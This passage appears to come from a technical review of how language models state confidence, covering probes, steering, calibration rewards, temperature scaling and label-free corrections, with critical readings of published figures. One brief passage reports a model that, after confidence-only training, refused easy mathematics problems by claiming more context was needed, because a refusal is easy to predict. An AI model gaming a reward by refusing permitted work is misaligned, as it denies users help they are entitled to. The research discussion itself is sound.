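Even if a model stated the probe's predictions exactly as its confidence, its stated uncertainty would rise by less than its error rate. The probe explained 55% of the variance in success rates on test questions. If its predictions are calibrated, the slope of error on uncertainty is 1. The product of that slope and the slope of uncertainty on error is the squared correlation, which here is 0.55, so stated uncertainty would rise by about 0.55 percentage points on average for each one-point rise in error rate. The model's activations may contain more information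 than a linear probe can extract. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that non-linear probes outperformed linear ones in every model and layer it tested.

### When the model solves and rates together

Miao and Ungar also constructed directions more simply, by subtracting the average activations for low-confidence cases from those for high-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy. When Qwen2.5-7B only rated its confidence, the cosine between the two directions reached +0.26. When it rated its confidence and solved the problem in response to a single prompt, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a hard problem registers as confidence.

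The experiment doesn't establish that explanation. The joint prompt puts the rating before the solution, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, so the model had not yet written any reasoning that could interfere. The two figures also come from different layers, +0.26 from layer 21 and −0.63 from layer 15. But the cosine was negative in every layer with the joint prompt, so the instruction to solve the problem seems to change how the model represents its confidence.

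### Steering the stated number

If researchers can change a model's output by using a direction, the two are more than correlated. To build a steering vector, Miao and Ungar prompted the model on each question with eleven different notes that encouraged high or low confidence. For each question, they took the average activations when the model stated more than 75% confidence and subtracted the average when it stated less than 25%. They then averaged these differences over questions. Comparing replies to the same question prevents its subject or difficulty from affecting the vector.

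Adding a multiple of this vector while the model writes its rating changes the rating. On competition mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence averaged 45% without steering, 18% with a multiple of −0.75 and 86% with +0.75. To improve calibration, Miao and Ungar chose the multiple for each question to make the stated confidence match the success rate the probe predicted.

| Mathematics problems | ECE without steering | ECE with steering | Improvement |
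|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 points | 3.7 points | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 points | 3.3 points | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 points | 10.7 points | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar describe the gain as four- to sevenfold, but the figures for individual models range from 3.4 to 10.6.

The steered confidence contains no information about accuracy beyond the probe's prediction, which a developer could show to the user directly. The improvement therefore depends on the labelled answers used to train the probe. A steering vector made from mathematics problems also changed stated confidence on trivia and general knowledge, but that test did not measure whether the changed confidence matched accuracy.

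### Changes to the readout after confidence training

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) examined how training that rewards accurate confidence changes a model's internal activity. The training cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.383 to 0.049 and left accuracy almost unchanged. They estimated from each layer's activations which confidence digit the model was heading towards. Before training, both right and wrong answers ended up with high digits. After training, the late layers shifted wrong answers towards lower digits.

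The training changed the model's output probabilities mainly at the confidence digit and hardly affected the reasoning before it. The overall geometry of the activations at that digit, measured by how similar different cases are, stayed nearly the same in every layer. But training a model to flag doubtful steps while it reasoned changed the geometry of the late layers considerably.

Guo and colleagues infer that confidence training sharpens a signal that the model already had. This is plausible, but a small change in geometry doesn't prove it, because the similarity measure mostly reflects the largest differences between cases, and a new confidence signal could be much smaller than those.

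### Probes on unfamiliar data

Like the probe for outdated facts, a probe for correctness relies on labels that are not available to the model. If the activation pattern that accompanies correct answers differs between subjects, a probe can work well in each subject even if the model has no single internal signal of correctness that it could put into words.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data. Their score measures how well a probe picks out the answers to discard, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. These are the results of a middle-layer probe on questions with short answers:

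| Data used to train the probe | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Same set of questions | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Many other sets | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| One other set, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Several sets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| One set, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| No training: probability of the whole answer | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The probability of the whole answer, which needs no labels, beat this probe whenever the probe was trained on a different dataset. On long answers, neither method worked well on datasets the probe wasn't trained on, but a separate probe trained on each dataset could still detect errors in answers from that dataset. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the information remains in the model's internal activity, but its relation to correctness changes between datasets.

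Other results are more favourable. *No Answer Needed* (2025) compared a probe that uses only the model's activations on the question with a classifier that uses a general numerical summary of the question's text. The classifier did slightly better on familiar data and clearly worse on new data, which suggests that the probe had found something specific to the model. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested whether models could keep track of which obligation belonged to which entity. In all six models, a fixed probe continued to outperform the model's own confidence when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed, although the task stayed the same. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes transferred reasonably well within a domain and inconsistently between domains.

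The advantage of probes can also depend on the questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.94 for probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and 0.44 to 0.64 for measures based on the output. The two performed about equally on ordinary questions. A model that has absorbed a misconception repeats it confidently, so measures based on its output can miss the error. The probe may have detected information about the truth that the output didn't reflect, or it may have learned from its labels to recognize popular misconceptions.

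A probe that can detect a mistake in a model's working may still be unable to predict whether the final answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted a mistake in an early step of arithmetic problems. Probes distinguished the corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants tested. But among the corrupted problems, the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. Stated confidence collapsed to two extreme values, which had similar error rates. Goel and colleagues describe this as knowing but not saying. However, the probes had learned only to recognise a planted mistake, and every problem in the second comparison contained one. A probe trained on whether the final answer was wrong might have done better.

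### Ranking answers and responding to error

Better ranking doesn't guarantee that confidence will change more when the error rate changes. Suppose a probe separates questions into an easier group, which the model gets right 90% of the time, and a harder group, which it gets right 50% of the time. One version of the probe assigns the groups confidences of 90% and 50%, and another assigns 72% and 70%. Both rank the questions identically, so they have the same AUROC. If the share of easier questions falls from a half to a fifth, accuracy drops by 12 points. Average confidence also drops by 12 points in the first version, but by only 0.6 points in the second, a slope of 0.05.

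For most of these measures, researchers have published average quality or ranking and not the size of the response:

| Measure | Evidence on its response to growing error |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Measured; slopes from about 0 to 0.95 on the life-table questions |
| Token probability | Fell with accuracy when Yu and Zhou replaced familiar names in five small models; no slope published |
| Agreement among answers | Answers vary more on harder sets; no slope published |
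| Probes | About 0.55 within familiar questions, derived from Miao and Ungar's figures; only ranking tested on unfamiliar ones |
| Steered confidence | Average calibration on one set of mathematics problems |
| Confidence after Guo and colleagues' training | Average calibration and the share of wrong answers with high confidence |

To measure how a probe responds to harder questions, researchers could train it on easy ones, fix the conversion from its reading to a probability, and apply both to the harder ones. Having the model answer each question many times would estimate its true success rate. If the predicted probability fell less than the success rate, they could retrain the probe on labelled hard questions. An improvement would show that the activations contained information about the harder questions that the original probe had missed, but not that the model could use that information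 without the new labels.

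## Training and correction methods tried on unfamiliar tasks

If a model's confidence barely falls when its errors increase, a developer can retrain the model or adjust its stated confidence afterwards. Both methods can work very well on the kind of question used to fit them. On other subjects, the remaining errors in confidence are usually larger, and few trials report whether confidence fell as much as accuracy did.

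### What training on text rewards

In the first stage of training, a language model predicts the next token in a huge collection of text. Its penalty is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a certain word follows a phrase 70% of the time. A model that gives the word a probability of $q$ has an expected loss of

$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

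if we treat all other tokens as a single alternative. The loss is 0.61 when $q$ is 0.7 and 0.93 when $q$ is 0.95, and no other value of $q$ does better than 0.7. A loss that is lowest at the true probability is called proper. The Brier score is also proper.

Training with a proper loss doesn't guarantee calibration if the model is too simple to represent the true probabilities. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example in which logistic regression, a standard statistical model, is badly calibrated. The true probability rises in steps, from 0 to 0.5 to 1, but logistic regression can only fit a smooth curve. They prove that a predictor is close to calibrated exactly when no smooth adjustment of its outputs would reduce its loss by much. They informally conjecture that large networks often meet this condition because training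 would already have made such an easy improvement.

The result concerns the average loss over one distribution of data. On different data, a simple adjustment might greatly reduce the loss, and the original training did not reward that adjustment.

Log loss also rewards calibrated token probabilities, which are different from accurate statements of confidence. When the text contains "I'm 90% sure", a model lowers its loss by predicting the number the writer chose. It can therefore have well-calibrated probabilities for the answer and still copy people's habits when stating its confidence.

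### Rewards for right answers and for honest confidence

Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a right answer usually scores 1 and a wrong one 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that both training and the usual tests reward models, like students in an exam, for guessing rather than admitting uncertainty. It recommends that the leading benchmarks change their scoring.

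Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead change the reward. They subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence as a penalty. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $q$, the expected rewards are

$$\text{right or wrong only:}\quad \mathbb{E}[R] = p$$

$$\text{with the Brier penalty:}\quad \mathbb{E}[R] = p - \bigl[\,p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\,\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

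The right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence $q$, so the model gains nothing by reporting doubt. With the Brier penalty, the reward is highest on average when $q$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is right. If $p$ is 0.6, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, and stating 100% gives 0.20. When $q$ equals $p$, the average reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward and also draws on confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

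The formula needs the reward for being right. With the Brier penalty alone, an answer that has a 60% chance of being right and is given with 60% confidence scores −0.24 on average, whereas a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores 0. Log loss causes the same problem even with the reward included, because the 60% answer then scores 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, which is still below 0. Damani and colleagues prove that combining the reward with the Brier penalty avoids this problem.

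In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give right answers, then trained it further on confidence alone. Its answers became much shorter, and it began to refuse easy problems. When given a problem asking for the value of $x$ that makes two vectors parallel, it gave a confidence of 0.003 and a response that more context was needed. A refusal is certain to be marked wrong, so its mark is easy to predict.

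Like log loss, these rewards are averages over the training questions. If training uses only mathematics, two models that state identical confidence on every mathematics problem earn the same reward, even if one is badly overconfident about history. Whether the training carries over to history depends on which features of a mathematics problem the model learned to associate with failure, and on whether those features also signal failure in history. Finding out requires testing the model on other subjects.

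### A confidence reward on unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers normally require combining two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model saw many it was likely to get wrong. They then tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and science.

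| Training | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward and a separate confidence classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward stated close to 100% confidence in nearly every answer, as the calculation predicts. This follows from its accuracy and ECE, which add up to 1 on HotpotQA and the other datasets.

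The Brier penalty also reduced the error on the unfamiliar sets, but the remaining error was seven times as large as on HotpotQA. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, ECE was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere. The model's confidences were also less consistent on unfamiliar sets. When it gave several different answers to a question, at most one of which could be right, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

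The reward seems to matter more than the reasoning about uncertainty that came with it. When the model trained only for right answers was asked to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on the other sets fell from 0.46 to 0.39. The model trained with the Brier penalty reached 0.26 without that analysis.

### CoCA and confidence stated before the answer

Li and colleagues' method, CoCA, has the model state its confidence before it answers. In training, the model attempts each problem several times, and the target for its confidence is the share of attempts that succeed. CoCA applies the confidence reward only to the tokens that state the confidence, and the correctness reward only to the answer. The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on mathematics alone. The table shows ECE before and after training.

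| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.77 → 0.09 | 0.41 → 0.09 | 0.72 → 0.09 |
| 3B | 0.54 → 0.09 | 0.30 → 0.28 | 0.66 → 0.14 |
| 7B | 0.52 → 0.10 | 0.22 → 0.16 | 0.58 → 0.26 |

The gain carried over almost completely for the smallest model and much less consistently for the others. A probe trained on the 7B model's activations for the same mathematics problems did far worse on programming, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.71.

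Li and colleagues don't report mean confidence, but it can be estimated from ECE, which is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. On GSM8K (school mathematics problems), the trained 7B model was right 93% of the time with an ECE of 0.06, so its mean confidence was between 87% and 99%. On SimpleQA (short questions about obscure facts), it was right 4% of the time with an ECE of 0.26. Since nearly every answer was wrong, its mean confidence there must have been close to 30%. The slope of uncertainty on error between the two datasets is therefore roughly 0.6 to 0.8. The same calculation for the model before training gives at most about 0.2.

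This is good evidence that CoCA made confidence respond to difficulty, but SimpleQA is both harder than GSM8K and less like the training data, so a model that became less confident about anything unlike mathematics would also do well. The 3B model may have learned to do something like this. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it was right 73% of the time, yet its ECE rose from 0.27 to 0.39 with training. Because confidence can't exceed 100%, overconfidence can account for at most 0.27 of the 0.39, so the model must have been underconfident on many problems it could solve.

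### CALIBER and the distance confidence falls

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models to state their confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. The training target for the first is the share of 32 attempts that succeed, as in CoCA, and for the second it is whether the answer the model gave is right. They trained a 7B and a 30B model on 30,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on new mathematics problems, GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

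The confidence a model states after reasoning can reflect difficulties it had while reasoning. In one problem, 196 people have caught flu after two rounds of infection, and the task is to find how many people each person infects per round. The 7B model set up the wrong equation, found that its solution wasn't a whole number, and guessed 14 when the answer is 13. Its confidence fell from 80% before reasoning to 30% afterwards.

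Finlay and colleagues publish the average confidence for right and wrong answers separately. Weighting these averages by accuracy gives the mean confidence on each set, which is then used to calculate the slope of uncertainty on error. For the two comparison models in the table, mean confidence is calculated from accuracy and ECE, which works because nearly all their answers have about the same confidence.

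| | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | Slope, mathematics to SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIBER 30B: accuracy | 82% | 58% | 57% | 5% | |
| CALIBER 30B: confidence | 83% | 59% | 68% | 45% | 0.49 |
| CALIBER 7B: accuracy | 78% | 38% | 63% | 5% | |
| CALIBER 7B: confidence | 77% | 43% | 71% | 35% | 0.58 |
| 30B, right-or-wrong reward: confidence | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 0 |
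| 30B, CoCA-lite: confidence | 80% or 85% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 to 0.06 |

CALIBER's confidence fell about half as much as its accuracy between mathematics and SimpleQA. On GPQA, the 30B model's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy. But on SimpleQA, where 95% of its answers were wrong, the same model still stated 44% confidence in its wrong answers.

CoCA-lite is a simplified version of CoCA that Finlay and colleagues built for comparison. On mathematics its ECE was 0.023, close to CALIBER's 0.022, but its AUROC was only 0.508. It stated about 80% confidence whatever the question, like the constant model with perfect average calibration. On SimpleQA its ECE was 0.756. These results aren't a fair test of full CoCA, because CoCA-lite applies one combined reward to the whole reply. When Li and colleagues used a combined reward in this way on their own model, its AUROC on programming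 fell from 0.74 to 0.52, although its ECE on mathematics improved slightly.

A model can also have a low ECE on an unfamiliar set when its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. The 7B CALIBER model had an ECE of 0.093 on GPQA, the best of the seven models of that size, but its AUROC was only 0.585. Its average confidence was 47% on right answers and 41% on wrong ones. Its overall confidence was suitably low for a hard set, but a user could hardly tell from it which answers to check.

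Finlay and colleagues suggest that CALIBER does better on new subjects because stating a confidence before reasoning teaches the model to notice hard types of question. Their figures for the 30B model don't fit this explanation well. Its confidence before reasoning was 93% on mathematics and 88% on SimpleQA, a slope of about 0.07, so almost all of the adjustment came after it had reasoned and answered. The 7B model's confidence before reasoning changed more, with a slope of about 0.5. Matching each number to its own target seems to help, since swapping the two targets raised ECE on SimpleQA from 0.399 to 0.536 in the 30B model and from 0.296 to 0.529 in the 7B model.

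### Temperature scaling and a moving error rate

Temperature scaling leaves the model as it is and corrects its token probabilities. If the model gives option $i$ a raw score of $z_i$, the corrected probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is a single positive number chosen to minimise log loss on questions with known answers. A value above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a value below 1 makes them more extreme.

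Suppose a question has two options and the preferred one scores 4 points higher. Without correction, the model's confidence is 98%. If such answers turn out to be right 80% of the time, the best temperature is about 2.9, which lowers the confidence to 80%. If the facts then change so that answers with the same 4-point lead are right only 60% of the time, the best temperature would be about 9.9, but the method doesn't detect the change. The confidence stays at 80% until somebody collects new marked answers and refits the temperature.

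After temperature scaling, a model's confidence can still fall on harder questions if its raw scores move closer together. But if the raw scores don't change with difficulty, temperature scaling can't make the confidence change with it. Conformal adjustment of numerical ranges has the same limit because it also applies one factor to every range. With two answer options, temperature scaling also keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC stays the same.

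Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested how well a temperature transfers, using four older open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also tested their own method, CALM, which changes the model itself. CALM alternates between training the model to predict the right answers in the training data and adjusting a scale and a shift for each token so that the probabilities on held-out questions have high entropy, meaning they are spread more evenly. The table shows ECE on multiple-choice exam questions.

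| | Llama-3.1 | Vicuna | OLMo 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.178 | 0.058 | 0.112 | 0.335 |
| Temperature scaling, same kind of question | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Temperature scaling, unfamiliar questions | 0.251 | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.274 |
| CALM, same kind of question | 0.175 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.253 |
| CALM, unfamiliar questions | 0.105 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.082 |

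Temperature scaling was the best method overall on familiar questions, but on unfamiliar ones it made two of the four models worse than they were without correction. CALM improved all four on unfamiliar questions. When Jin and colleagues trained on one set of open questions and tested on another, CALM lowered the average calibration error from 0.085 to 0.067.

In the table, CALM worked much better for Llama-3.1 and Mistral after training on general instructions than after training on the exam questions themselves. If CALM had learned when the models fail on exam questions, training on those questions should have worked better. Raising entropy lowers confidence whether or not errors have increased, so the results may mostly reflect how much each training run happened to lower confidence. These two models also varied most between repeated runs, and Mistral's accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. Jin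 and colleagues report neither AUROC nor average confidence, so their results don't show whether CALM's confidence follows error.

### Correcting confidence without marked answers

Most of the methods so far need to know which answers are right. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) instead use agreement between repeated answers. They have the model answer each of several hundred questions twice and record only whether the two answers agree. They then sort the questions by a confidence score, such as the token probability of the first answer. If the two answers agree 80% of the time when the score is around 0.95, the method replaces 0.95 with 0.80. One pair of answers gives little information about a question, but the average over many questions with similar scores is reliable. After the correction is in place,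 the model needs to answer each new question only once.

The researchers tested two versions of a correction on nine reasoning models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Nemotron families. One version adjusts the token probabilities directly. The other first learns a new score from the model's internal activity by predicting whether the two answers will agree. To test whether the correction carries over to new languages, they fitted it on mathematics problems in some of eight languages and applied it to problems in the others.

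| ECE | Raw token probabilities | Corrected token probabilities | Corrected learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, same set | 0.102 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| Mathematics, different set | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| Mathematics, other languages | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Factual questions, same set | 0.293 | 0.094 | 0.119 |
| Factual questions, different set | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |

The learned score kept most of its advantage over token probabilities when the language changed, with an ECE of 0.08 against 0.14. On a different set of mathematics problems, it lost nearly all of that advantage, and the direct correction made calibration worse than no correction. The relation between token probability and agreement evidently differs from one set to another.

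The direct correction also lowered ECE without improving separation. Over all 36 combinations of model and question set, it reduced ECE on familiar questions from 0.197 to 0.069, but AUROC fell from 0.655 to 0.647. The learned score raised AUROC to 0.708 when it was learned from five model answers per question.

Zollo and colleagues prove that, with enough questions, their corrected confidence matches the rate of agreement. The proof assumes that new questions come from the same source as the old ones, so it doesn't apply when the source changes, as they acknowledge. Even on familiar questions, it guarantees nothing about correctness if the model repeats the same mistake.

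They also found that their method's ECE stayed fairly stable across question sets that varied in how accurately the models answered them, while the ECE of raw token probabilities rose as accuracy fell. Because they had fitted a new correction for each combination of model and question set, the stability shows that the correction is easy to refit, but not that confidence would still follow error under a fixed correction as questions get harder.

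### Measuring the response to error in a trial

A method can lower average ECE on unfamiliar tasks by making the model less confident about everything. Suppose a model states 95% confidence on two sets of questions and gets 80% right on one and 40% on the other. Its ECE is 0.15 and 0.55, or 0.35 on average. If training lowers its confidence to 60% on both sets, ECE becomes 0.20 on each. The average has fallen by nearly half, but the model still states the same confidence on both sets despite making far more errors on the second.

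To rule this out, a trial would have to report mean confidence and accuracy for every set, before and after training, which would give the slope directly. AUROC within each set would show whether the model also tends to give its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones. The sets should include unfamiliar tasks that the model does well on, because a model that has only learned to lower its confidence on unfamiliar material will be underconfident there, as the 3B CoCA model was on programming.

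Varying difficulty within one unfamiliar subject would also help, because a change of topic or format couldn't then explain the result. For example, researchers could train a model on mathematics and compare its slope on LifeEval's life-table questions before and after. The mathematics training wouldn't have taught the model how confident to be about ages at death.
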